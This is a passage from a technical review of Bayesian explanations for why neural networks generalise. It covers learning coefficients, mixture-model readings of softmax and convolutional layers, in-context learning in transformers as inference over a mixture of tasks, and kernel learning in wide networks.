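
In theory, as *Patterning* (2026) describes, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest coefficient among those with equal loss. If two solutions have coefficients of 50 and 60 and there are 10,000 examples, the formula favours the simpler one by a factor of about $10^{40}$. The more complex solution could offset this with an advantage of just 0.009 nats per example, and the required advantage shrinks as the data grow. A Bayesian learner should therefore move from simple to complex solutions as the data justify them.

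Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, warn that the usual sampling procedure for estimating the learning coefficient λ has no known guarantee of convergence. They provide an algorithm that computes λ exactly, but only for models with two parameters. On small networks whose layers reuse the same weights, they found that adding layers can lower λ. For larger networks, there are exact results in special cases, such as networks without nonlinear activations, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds upper bounds for a wider class. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports estimates below the theoretical values when the inputs cover only a limited range. It attributes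 the gap to extra singularities on such a range, but an estimator biased downwards would produce the same pattern.

Being singular doesn't by itself give a network a small λ, either. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies networks with polynomial activations and proves that, at certain singular points of the set of functions they can represent, λ is half of what remains when the number of dimensions of symmetry is subtracted from the number of parameters. Symmetries such as rescaling typically remove about one parameter per hidden unit, and a unit in an image network may have hundreds of weights. A large reduction in λ has to come from other sources, mainly a true function that is much simpler than the network.

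A low exponent may not mean a large volume at the precision that matters, because the formula omits the constant factor. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume around a solution directly, to compare networks that generalise well with networks that don't. The direct estimate needs only a few samples, whereas the usual estimator of λ takes many passes through the data.

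### The limits of large-sample theory

These results all describe a posterior, but training produces a single set of weights. Murfet and colleagues list the relation between the two as an open problem. Some researchers argue that the noise in small-batch training makes the weights move roughly as a sample from the posterior would. If so, training would also tend towards solutions with low learning coefficients. If not, training may fail to find a solution even when the posterior strongly favours it, much as it failed to find the hand-built solution to the odd-or-even task.

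The theory also keeps the network fixed and lets the number of examples grow without limit, whereas an overparameterised network has fewer examples than weights. The $y=abx$ model shows how this limit can mislead. A true slope of 0.001 counts as nonzero, so with 10,000 examples the formula gives a penalty of 4.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for a slope of zero. But the standard error of the slope is 0.01 at that sample size, which is too large to distinguish the two slopes.

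If someone assigns ten labels to images at random, the true rule gives each label a probability of one in ten for every image, and a network can represent this by setting its last layer to zero. In theory, with enough examples the posterior will settle on that rule and stop fitting individual labels. But the networks that made generalisation look mysterious fit random labels perfectly, with far fewer examples than the theory requires.

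## Networks read as mixtures over hidden groups or tasks

Gelman and Vehtari also suggested that unsupervised models are mixture models with unknown group memberships. The mixture priors in the previous section grouped a network's weights. This section is about groups of inputs, such as images of the same digit, and groups of examples from the same prediction problem.

The last layer of an ordinary classifier already computes memberships in a mixture. Suppose that inputs $x$ come from several Gaussian clusters with means $\mu_j$, proportions $\pi_j$ and a shared covariance matrix $V$. By Bayes' rule, the responsibility of cluster $j$ for $x$ is

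$$r_j(x)=\frac{\pi_j\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(x-\mu_j)^{\top}V^{-1}(x-\mu_j)\big)}{\sum_k \pi_k\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(x-\mu_k)^{\top}V^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\big)}.$$

Multiplying out the squares puts the same term, $-\tfrac12x^{\top}V^{-1}x$, into every exponent, so it cancels. What remains in each exponent is linear in $x$:

$$r_j(x)=\frac{e^{a_j\cdot x+b_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k\cdot x+b_k}},\qquad a_j=V^{-1}\mu_j,\qquad b_j=\log\pi_j-\tfrac12\mu_j^{\top}V^{-1}\mu_j.$$

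This is the softmax function, which most classification networks use to turn their final scores into probabilities. For the ordinary and selective schools of the first section, with centres at 480 and 560, the log-odds that a school with average $x$ is selective are −1.39 + 0.2(x − 520). Each extra point multiplies the odds by 1.22, and a school with an average of 540 has a 93% probability of being selective, as before. If the two kinds of school had different standard deviations, the squared terms would not cancel and the log-odds would be quadratic in $x$.

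Conversely, for any softmax layer, we can build a mixture whose responsibilities are exactly the layer's probabilities by setting $V$ to the identity matrix, taking $\mu_j=a_j$ and choosing proportions that reproduce the biases. Because this construction works for any weights, including those of a network trained on random labels, it can't explain generalisation. It also doesn't imply that the layer's inputs form Gaussian clusters, since training fits only the probabilities of the labels given the inputs. In supervised training, the memberships are also known, because they are the labels.

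### Rectified units and pooling as inference

Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, extended the mixture reading from the last layer to a whole convolutional network. Their deep rendering mixture model is a description of how images arise. An object's class $c$ and some nuisance variables $g$, such as its position and pose, select a template $\mu_{cg}$. A switch $a$, equal to 1 or 0, determines whether the template appears in a given patch $I$ of the image:

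$$I=a\,\mu_{cg}+\text{noise}.$$

To classify an image, Patel and colleagues look for the single most probable combination of class, nuisances and switch. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then turning the switch on changes the log-probability of the patch by

$$u=\frac{\mu_{cg}\cdot I}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\mu_{cg}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is a linear score with a weight vector and a bias. When on and off are equally likely beforehand, the better setting contributes $u$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise, which is the output of a ReLU unit. If the nuisance is position, the same template applies everywhere in the image, as in a convolutional layer. Finding the best position means keeping the largest score, an operation that convolutional networks call max-pooling.

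The match depends on maximising over the hidden variables instead of averaging over them. Averaging over the switch would replace the ReLU with log(1 + eᵘ), apart from a constant. This function is 0.69 at $u=0$, where the ReLU is 0, but the two are almost identical at $u=10$. Scores are large when the noise is small, so Patel and colleagues take the limit of no noise in their proofs. In that limit, one explanation of the image is far more probable than all the others.

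For a deep network, the model splits the nuisances into levels. Each level applies one of several transformations to the template from the level above, from the abstract object down to the pixels. With three levels and ten transformations at each, the model can produce 1,000 versions of every object from 30 transformations. Inference runs from the pixels up and takes one maximum per level, and each step is a layer of convolution, ReLU and pooling. Moving the maximum inside the product of transformations is valid only when the quantities that multiply it are non-negative, so *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model* (2016) states the equivalence for a version with non-negative templates.

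The derivation also assumes equally likely classes and nuisances, and noise that is independent across pixels. In the mixture, the formula for $u$ makes each bias depend on the length of its template, but an ordinary network learns weights and biases freely. Patel and colleagues therefore relax this constraint in the final step so that the mixture matches the network. The model gives a reason for the operations in a convolutional network, but the weights that training finds need not correspond to any rendering model.

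Patel and colleagues trained the mixture model itself, alternating between inferring the hidden variables and updating the templates. On the standard handwritten digits, a five-layer version had a test error of 0.89%, compared with 0.81% for the corresponding convolutional network. A one-layer version reached an error of 1.5% after 18 passes through the data, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. The mixture helped most when labels were scarce. With labels for only 100 of the 60,000 training images, the five-layer model had an error of 3.50%. Adding the non-negativity constraint and a term that keeps the inferred classes close to their known frequencies reduced this to 0.57%. The best competing method in their comparison had an error of 0.93%, and a convolutional network trained without the unlabelled images had an error of 22.98%.

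In that experiment, most memberships were unknown, and a model of how images arise could learn from images without labels. The advantage in accuracy disappeared when every label was available. The results support using mixtures to learn from unlabelled data, but they don't explain why an ordinary convolutional network generalises after ordinary training.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that a network trained only to recognise objects would learn about nuisances such as position, pose and lighting. They trained one on rendered images of objects such as cars and cats, and could read all three from its layers with a linear formula. Their model implies this result, but so does any account in which a network must process an object's position and pose to recognise it.

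### Hidden layers as priors

Lan and Barner (2019) make a stronger claim, about generalisation itself, in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning*. They describe a convolutional network as a Bayesian hierarchical model in which the early layers form a prior and the later layers form a likelihood. Each layer defines a probability distribution whose energy is minus the layer's activations, so high activations mean high probability. On this account, extra hidden units improve the prior, and the better prior constrains the rest of the network.

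To test this on images with a known distribution, they made 20,000 synthetic images of digits, each 32 by 32 pixels, with pixel values that follow a Gaussian of variance 1,024. They used half for training. They then compared the histogram of the first layer's summed outputs with the Gaussian, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Two networks differed only in the number of filters in the second convolutional layer, 60 in one and 36 in the other. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the larger network had a lower test error and a lower divergence from the Gaussian (0.94 against 1.59).

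Lan and Barner give the networks 1,680 and 1,330 parameters and call them overparameterised because an image has 1,024 pixels. Neither network would be overparameterised relative to the 10,000 training examples. But the count of 1,680 seems to be based on second-layer filters with one input channel instead of 20, and to omit the output layer. With ordinary layers of the stated sizes, the networks would have about 45,000 and 27,000 parameters, so they probably were overparameterised, though not for the reason given.

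A more serious problem is that the histogram carries no information about the digits. Every image has nearly the same histogram, whichever digit it shows, and shuffling the pixels would not change it. In one test, the first layer matched the Gaussian less closely than the raw image did (0.83 against 0.62), so the layer had not brought the image closer to the supposed prior.

The claim also fails when the labels are random. The larger network again fitted its training data and had a very high test error. But on the test image that Lan and Barner show, its first layer matched the Gaussian better than before, with a divergence of 0.60. They conclude that the network still learned a good prior and that the likelihood was at fault. But if a network that generalises and one that doesn't have equally good priors, the prior can't explain the difference. A distribution over inputs also isn't the kind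 of prior that regularisation requires, because it doesn't make any labelling rule more or less probable.

Their companion paper, *Explicitly Bayesian Regularizations in Deep Learning* (2019), compares networks with 4, 12 and 20 filters in the first layer. The networks with more filters again had a closer match and a lower test error, but adding filters also changes everything else the network can compute. Two or three small networks on one artificial data set can't separate these explanations, and the random-label results are evidence against the explanation Lan and Barner prefer.

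### Mixtures of training tasks

The closest comparisons between networks and mixtures come from problems simple enough to have an exact Bayesian answer. A transformer can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with linear regression.

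Each task in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues is a vector $w$ of eight coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs $(x_j,y_j)$, where $y_j=w\cdot x_j$ plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25, and the transformer predicts each $y$ from the pairs before it. They fixed a set of $M$ training tasks and generated each training prompt from one of them, chosen at random, with new inputs and noise. The prompts therefore come from a mixture with $M$ components, and the component that generated each prompt is unknown.

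For this mixture, the predictor with the lowest possible expected training loss is an average of the training tasks, weighted by their responsibilities for the prompt:

$$\hat w_{\text{mix}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}r_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad r_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-w^{(l)}\cdot x_j)^2\big)}.$$

If a prompt can come from any task in the Gaussian population, the best predictor is ridge regression, the squared-penalty estimate that corresponds to a Gaussian prior:

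$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt.

Suppose each task has a single coefficient, and the two training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1. Given the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, the mixture estimates a slope of 0.999, while ridge regression shrinks its estimate to 0.8. Now suppose a new task has a slope of 0.5, and the prompt contains ten examples at $x=1$ whose $y$ values average 0.5. Ridge regression estimates 0.49. The mixture estimates almost exactly 1, because it can put weight only on the two training slopes, and 1 fits the examples much better than −1. Further examples from this task would concentrate the weight on 1 even more.

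The mixture average treats the hundred schools in the sample as the only ones that exist, while ridge regression treats them as a sample from a population. Only ridge regression is useful for a school outside the sample.

### When a transformer leaves the mixture

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the mixture average, doing well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and predicted new tasks much better than the mixture average did, but its training loss was higher than the mixture average's would have been.

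Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task. For small sets of tasks, the extra training brought the transformer closer to the mixture average, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. They call this point the task diversity threshold. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it for four times as long didn't change that.

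Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the mixture with a Gaussian bump and chose the bump width that gave the best predictions on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so smoothing over the training tasks does not explain the result. The training tasks also did not have to cover the space of possible tasks densely. Each doubling of the number of coefficients, from 8 to 16 to 32, only doubled the threshold, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

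This resembles the wider puzzle of generalisation, in that training finds a rule that works on new tasks although another rule fits the training tasks better. A transformer of this size has about 1.6 million weights, and 32,768 tasks have only about 262,000 coefficients between them, so it probably had room to store the tasks, but it may have lacked the means to compute 32,768 responsibilities in one pass. The resemblance to overparameterisation is also only partial, because training used at least 128 million prompts, far more than the number of weights, and never repeated one.

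Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, so larger networks needed more varied tasks before they stopped predicting like the mixture.

### Fit against complexity

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks used in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) that whether it is Bayesian depends on the prior. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for a Gaussian population of tasks, and a learner with a strong enough preference for simple rules could reasonably choose it over the mixture average.

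They turned this idea into a formula by treating training itself as inference about which predictor to use. A memorising predictor, such as the mixture average, averages over the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, such as ridge regression, averages over the whole population. The transformer's output is modelled as a weighted average of the two, where the log-odds of the memorising one after $N$ training steps are

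$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

$L_M$ and $L_G$ are the average losses of the memorising and generalising predictors on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are their complexities, measured as the size of each predictor's code and data after compression by a file-compression program. The three remaining constants come from fitting the formula to the transformer's outputs.

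Early in training the complexity term dominates, which favours the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor usually has the lower loss, so its advantage grows with $N$ and eventually wins. This reproduces an effect that earlier researchers had found, in which a transformer first handles new tasks well and later loses the ability. More training tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch,

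$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,(L_G-L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time. The trade-off has the same general form as the one in Watanabe's theory.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and predicting draws from urns with unknown mixtures of balls. They fitted the three constants on some combinations of training time and task number and also checked the predictions on others. Across many network sizes and prompt lengths, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformer's regression predictions. In all three settings, the probability it assigned to the memorising predictor correlated at 0.98 or higher with how close the transformer's outputs were to that predictor's.

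This describes well when the switch happens, but its prior is partly fitted. The constant β sets how heavily complexity counts, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that β falls as the network's layers get wider. Wider networks memorised more, as the formula predicts for a lower β, but the formula doesn't derive that lower value from the network's weights. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers also multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five, because the compressed sizes did not reflect how easily the transformer memorised a few items.

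They also dispute that training past the threshold only moves a transformer towards ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one, and they expect it would eventually switch to that predictor. Nobody has trained one long enough to see this happen. Their network and training schedule also differed from those of Raventós and colleagues, so the two sets of thresholds are hard to compare.

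In their experiments, some transformers trained with a constant learning rate departed from the Bayesian path. They stopped partway to the memorising predictor, although they should have reached it under the formula. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed the gap. In one regression experiment, this worked when the learning rate rose to its peak over 500 steps but not over 5,000. Neither the prior nor the likelihood in the formula depends on the number of steps in that rise.

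### Bayesian outputs and what produces them

When each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn task, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian average over tasks, regardless of how it is computed. A flexible enough network that trains well on plenty of data should therefore approach that average. Consistent with this, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a mean squared gap below 0.01 between a trained transformer and the exact average over a mixture of task families.

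The match doesn't show how the network computes its output either. For example, gradient descent on a penalised squared error arrives at the ridge coefficients without representing any distribution. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes one reading in which a transformer approximates a Bayesian rule and another in which it runs an algorithm on the prompt. Theorists have shown that transformers can implement least squares, ridge regression and several related methods.

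Unusual inputs are a harder test because training doesn't directly push a network to match the Bayesian predictor on them. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols in which each symbol stands for a pair of values, and each half of the pair evolves independently of the other. They then shuffled the symbols, which broke the independence. An exact Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can never fully adapt. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol above the best achievable, and the transformer's was 2.309. This shared error is better evidence that the transformer behaves like the Bayesian predictor than agreement on ordinary sequences, where many good predictors would agree.

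Feder and Urbanke also mixed sequences from three families without labelling which family each sequence came from. After four symbols, the predictions of four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of the exact Bayesian average over families.

The match was poor when the structure was harder to find. In another experiment, the table that assigns symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the predictor had to infer the pairs from each sequence as it read it. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, compared with 0.038 for exact Bayesian prediction. They did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, which had an excess loss of 0.124. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040. How closely a transformer matches Bayesian prediction can therefore depend on its depth and how long it trains, even when the prior over sequences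 stays the same.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that identical predictions can come from different posteriors. In their example, a Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior give the same average coefficients and hence the same point predictions, although one posterior has a single peak and the other is spread over separate possibilities. They therefore have the transformer continue a prompt many times with its own outputs, and they estimate the task from each completed sequence. The distribution of these estimates is the posterior that the transformer's predictions imply. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, this distribution closely matched the exact posterior.

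For regression with eight training tasks, the method recovered the mixture's prior, and its posterior when the prompt came from a training task. When the prompt came from a new task, the implied posterior matched neither the mixture's posterior nor the one based on the Gaussian population. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and can't yet tell which is right. The transformer may depart from both predictors on unfamiliar prompts, or its continuations may violate a condition the method needs, roughly that the order of the examples doesn't matter in the long run. The same test on urns gave a good match even for unfamiliar prompts.

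This method also relies on outputs alone. Aswadi and colleagues cite evidence from inside networks, from experiments by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. A linear formula could recover the exact posterior over those states from the transformers' internal activations. At least some networks therefore contain this information, but recovering it doesn't establish that they use it to make predictions.

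## Wide networks and learned kernels

A kernel is a table with a row and a column for every input. Each entry records how similar a model takes two inputs to be before it sees any labels. The more similar a training input is to a new input, the more its label influences the new prediction. Suppose every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, and we have one training example, whose label $y$ includes noise of variance 0.1. For a new input with a similarity of 0.9 to that example, the best prediction is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 times $y$. For an input with a similarity of 0.1, it is 0.09 times $y$.

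The model behind this arithmetic is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel. A network with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a mixture of Gaussian processes, in which the kernel is the unknown variable that identifies the component.

### A kernel made of hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, where unit $r$ outputs $h_r(x)$:

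$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{r=1}^{H} v_r\,h_r(x),\qquad v_r\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt H$ keeps the outputs about the same size at any width. If we hold the units' incoming weights fixed, $f(x)$ is a sum of Gaussian values with known multipliers. The outputs are then a Gaussian process with kernel

$$K(x,x')=\frac{\tau^2}{H}\sum_{r=1}^{H}h_r(x)\,h_r(x'),$$

so two inputs are similar if they activate the same units. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, describes the first-layer weights as hyperparameters of this kernel. They have a prior of their own, and averaging over them gives the mixture.

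The network's prior on functions therefore has two levels, even though fixed weight decay gives the weights a single-level prior. The upper level comes from the architecture and doesn't require an added hyperprior.

Because the kernel is an average over $H$ independent units, it varies less as the layer gets wider. If each unit's output at some input is standard Gaussian, the average squared output has a standard deviation of 45% of its mean with ten units and 4.5% with a thousand. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is fixed and the network is a single Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and Hron, 2018) credits Radford Neal with this result for one hidden layer and extends it to deep networks.

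*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that in an infinitely wide network the posterior of the last hidden layer is identical to its prior, so the data do not change the upper level of the model. Aitchison points out that this rules out transfer learning, because data from one task cannot improve the features available for another. Infinitely wide Bayesian networks therefore cannot be used to answer Barak's objection about representations.

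Whether the data can change the kernels of a very wide network depends on what else grows with the width. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) explains that the log-prior on the kernels grows in proportion to the width while the log-likelihood does not, so the prior eventually outweighs the data. If the number of outputs grows too, the log-likelihood grows at the same rate as the log-prior, and the data can still change the kernels. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for linear networks by dividing the output by a further factor of $\sqrt H$ and rescaling the loss to match.

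Trained networks learn their kernels. Aitchison trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared its kernel on test images with the kernel of the corresponding infinite network. Before training, the two were highly correlated at every layer. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5 in the early layers and almost zero in the last ones. The final kernel was much closer to a table of which images belong to the same class, and since these were test images, the network had learned similarities that generalised to new images. The experiment rules out the fixed kernel as a description of this network. It doesn't show that a posterior over kernels is a better description, because Aitchison trained the network by ordinary gradient descent.

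He also did Bayesian inference as exactly as possible on tiny linear networks, averaging over 64,000 draws from the prior. With 20 training inputs, the networks that predicted best had the same width as the network that generated the data. When he changed the generating process so that no candidate model was correct, an intermediate width still predicted best. Yet he knew of no reports that widening an ordinary trained network makes it classify worse. The evidence conflicts for larger Bayesian neural networks, and *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) cites reports on both sides.

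### The hundred means as a network

In a linear network, each unit passes on a weighted sum without applying an activation function, and this makes the learned part of the kernel easy to isolate. Take the hundred noisy means again and give each one its own input, which is 1 for that mean and 0 for the rest. With one hidden layer, the network's prediction for mean $i$ is

$$\theta_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_r v_r w_{ri},\qquad v_r\sim N(0,1),\quad w_{ri}\sim N(0,\tau_0^2).$$

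This time, hold the output weights fixed instead. The hundred predictions are then independent Gaussian values with a shared variance,

$$\tau^2=\tau_0^2\,q,\qquad q=\frac1H\sum_r v_r^2.$$

This is the schools model with a known overall average. The scale $q$ has a gamma hyperprior centred on 1, whose spread depends on the network's width. Bassetti and colleagues prove that every fully connected linear network with one output is a mixture of this kind, with an independent gamma-distributed scale for each hidden layer. Like the models behind dropout, it is a scale mixture, but here the network's outputs on all inputs share the scale.

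For the hundred measurements, the marginal likelihood was highest at τ² = 1. Suppose we start from a prior variance that is too large, τ₀² = 4. The table gives the most probable τ² under the posterior (on a log scale), the weight this puts on each measurement, and the total expected squared error:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Layers × data ÷ width | Learned τ² | Weight on measurement | Squared error |
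|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 51 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 60 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.79 | 67 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 68 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 51 |

With ten units, the measurements shift the variance most of the way to its best value, but with a thousand units the hyperprior is so narrow that the variance barely changes. Ten layers of 100 units do about as well as one layer of ten units, because each layer's scale only has to fall to 0.90 for the product of the ten scales to reach 0.35.

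However, the narrow and deep networks do better here only because we chose the wrong variance. If τ₀² had been 1, the error would have been 50 in every row. MacKay's method also finds the right variance at any width, so in this example the network's built-in hierarchy gives no improvement over tuning a penalty.

### What depth adds to an exact fit

The shared variance affects the average prediction in this example because the measurements are noisy, so the prediction is a compromise between the prior and the data. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, study linear networks that fit the data exactly, with one output and fewer examples than input dimensions. They derive exact formulas for the posterior predictions and marginal likelihood at any depth and widths.

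The average prediction is the minimum-norm fit at every depth, width and prior variance. This is the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. The data can change only the model's uncertainty about directions in input space that the training examples do not cover. In the schools example, the spread among tested schools indicates how far an untested school is likely to be from the overall average, but the average is still the best single guess for that school.

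Let $P$ be the number of examples, $N_0$ the number of input dimensions and $\theta_*$ the minimum-norm coefficients. The marginal likelihood is highest when the variance in the uncovered directions matches what the covered ones suggest, which is

$$\nu=\frac{N_0}{P}\,\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2.$$

A network with $L$ hidden layers achieves this if the prior variance in each layer, before dividing by the width, is $\nu^{1/(L+1)}$. For $\nu = 16$, the variance is 4 with one hidden layer, 1.32 with nine and 1.03 with 99. The best variance therefore approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, whatever the data.

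Hanin and Zlokapa conclude that a deep enough network can learn ν from the data even if its designer always sets the variance to 1. When the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of examples, the result depends only on depth times examples divided by width, the ratio in the table above. For ν = 16, the learned variance is 5.8 at a ratio of 1, 12.8 at 10 and 15.6 at 100.

They offer this as a principled Bayesian reason to prefer deep networks. With the variance set to 1, a network of fixed depth has a lower marginal likelihood than one whose depth grows with its width, by a factor exponential in the width. But the two networks make the same average predictions, so a very large difference in marginal likelihood can reflect a better estimate of uncertainty with no gain in accuracy.

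The marginal likelihood distinguishes real labels from random ones in this model. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with 2,000 standard Gaussian inputs. If a linear rule with coefficients of length 1 produced the labels, the minimum-norm fit has a squared length of about 0.5. If the labels are random numbers with the same variance, the squared length is about 1. At the best prior variance, the log marginal likelihood is about 347 nats lower for the random labels, although the network fits both sets perfectly. A regression with no hidden layers and a tuned prior variance shows the same gap, so the gap can't be attributed to depth.

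### Rescaled kernels in nonlinear networks

With nonlinear units, each layer's kernel is still random given the one below, but there is no exact formula for the whole chain. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, propose an approximation called the equivalent Wishart ansatz, after the distribution that a linear network's kernel follows. They assume that random variation in each layer affects the output roughly as it would in a linear network. The output kernel is then the infinite-width kernel $K_\infty$ multiplied by one scale per layer:

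$$K = q_1 q_2\cdots q_L\,K_\infty.$$

Physicists call this rescaling renormalisation. Baglioni and colleagues describe the model as hierarchical Gaussian process regression, in which the scales follow "their own hyper-prior". Of the work discussed so far, theirs comes closest to deriving Gelman and Vehtari's claim for deep nonlinear networks, although the hyperprior comes from the layer widths, not the penalty.

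Baglioni and colleagues tested the theory by sampling the posteriors of networks with up to about ten hidden layers, using up to about 1,000 training examples. Most of the fully connected networks had 200 units per layer, so the deepest had several hundred thousand weights and were heavily overparameterised. The tasks were telling handwritten zeros from ones, telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and learning a linear rule from random inputs. They scored the theory on a scale where 0 means no better than the infinite-width prediction and 1 means a perfect match with the samples. For test error, the average score was 0.97 with ReLU and 0.95 with another activation function.

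A few learned scales therefore predict the test error of these networks well, but learning the scales does not always lower that error. On ten classes of clothing images, going from one hidden layer to five raised training accuracy from 93% to over 99% but lowered test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%. In two convolutional networks with a single output, using fewer channels made the kernel more flexible and lowered the training loss, but raised the test error. The theory predicted all of these trends.

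For fully connected networks with one output, the scales mostly affect the variance of the predictions. Baglioni and colleagues measured the average error of individual posterior draws, which includes this variance. Averaging the draws' predictions before computing the error would remove this variance and most of the benefit of a better scale.

In one of their experiments, they divided the output by an additional factor that grows with the square root of the width, which forces the hidden features to change more during learning. The last hidden layer's kernel then strongly separated the two classes, but a rescaled infinite-width kernel without this separation still predicted the test error well. The improvement over the ordinary scaling came almost entirely from lower variance. A network can thus have visibly learned features and still predict much as a fixed kernel with a well-chosen scale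 would.

Other architectures can learn more than a scale. With several outputs, each layer contributes a random matrix instead of a single number, and the data can change how the outputs vary together. In a convolutional network, the matrices reweight pairs of positions in the image, which also changes the average prediction for individual images. Bassetti and colleagues prove exact versions of both results for linear networks. Aitchison had noted that convolution also helps because sharing weights across positions leaves fewer independent values to average over. The kernel therefore varies more under the prior, and the data can shape it more easily.

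### Where the scales are not enough

The theory departed from the samples in deep networks with 2.5 times as many examples as units per layer. On random Gaussian inputs, the approximation error grew gradually with depth. Baglioni and colleagues suggest that small errors may accumulate from layer to layer, or that the kernel varies more in some directions than in others, which a single scale cannot represent.

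The other departure was an abrupt drop in training loss in ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers trained on cars and planes. The losses stayed at their predicted values for a long time before the drop, which in some cases also lowered the test error. Four sampling algorithms gave consistent results, and the drop became sharper in larger networks with the same ratio of examples to width. Nobody has yet explained the drop. With some algorithms the plateau lasted for millions of updates, so a shorter run would have appeared to confirm the theory.

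Aitchison shows that at the MAP estimate of a deep linear network, the kernels shift layer by layer from the similarities among the inputs towards the similarities among the labels. This happens at any width, even in the infinite-width limit. In posterior samples, the shift disappears as the network gets much wider than its number of outputs. The MAP estimate is closer than the posterior to what practitioners compute, but Aitchison suggests that its extra flexibility could lead to overfitting.

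Richer features can appear when there are more data. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) study networks with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the input dimension. The number of examples is comparable to the number of weights and far larger than in the experiments of Baglioni and colleagues. A second network with the same architecture generates the labels from Gaussian inputs, and the learner knows the correct prior.

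With few examples, the learner matches only combinations of the generating network's weights. With more examples, its hidden units begin to align with individual units of that network, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. The units with the strongest effect on the output specialise first, and if all units have equal effects, nearly all specialise at once. A fixed kernel multiplied by a single scale cannot describe a network whose units have learned particular features.

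For some target functions, specialised solutions were hard to find. Some of the algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tried got stuck in worse solutions. Others, including Adam, a standard method for training networks, took time that grew exponentially with the input dimension.

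## Double descent under tuned penalties

In many experiments where researchers train larger and larger networks on the same data, test error falls, then rises, then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Textbook statistics predicts the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can first fit the training data exactly.

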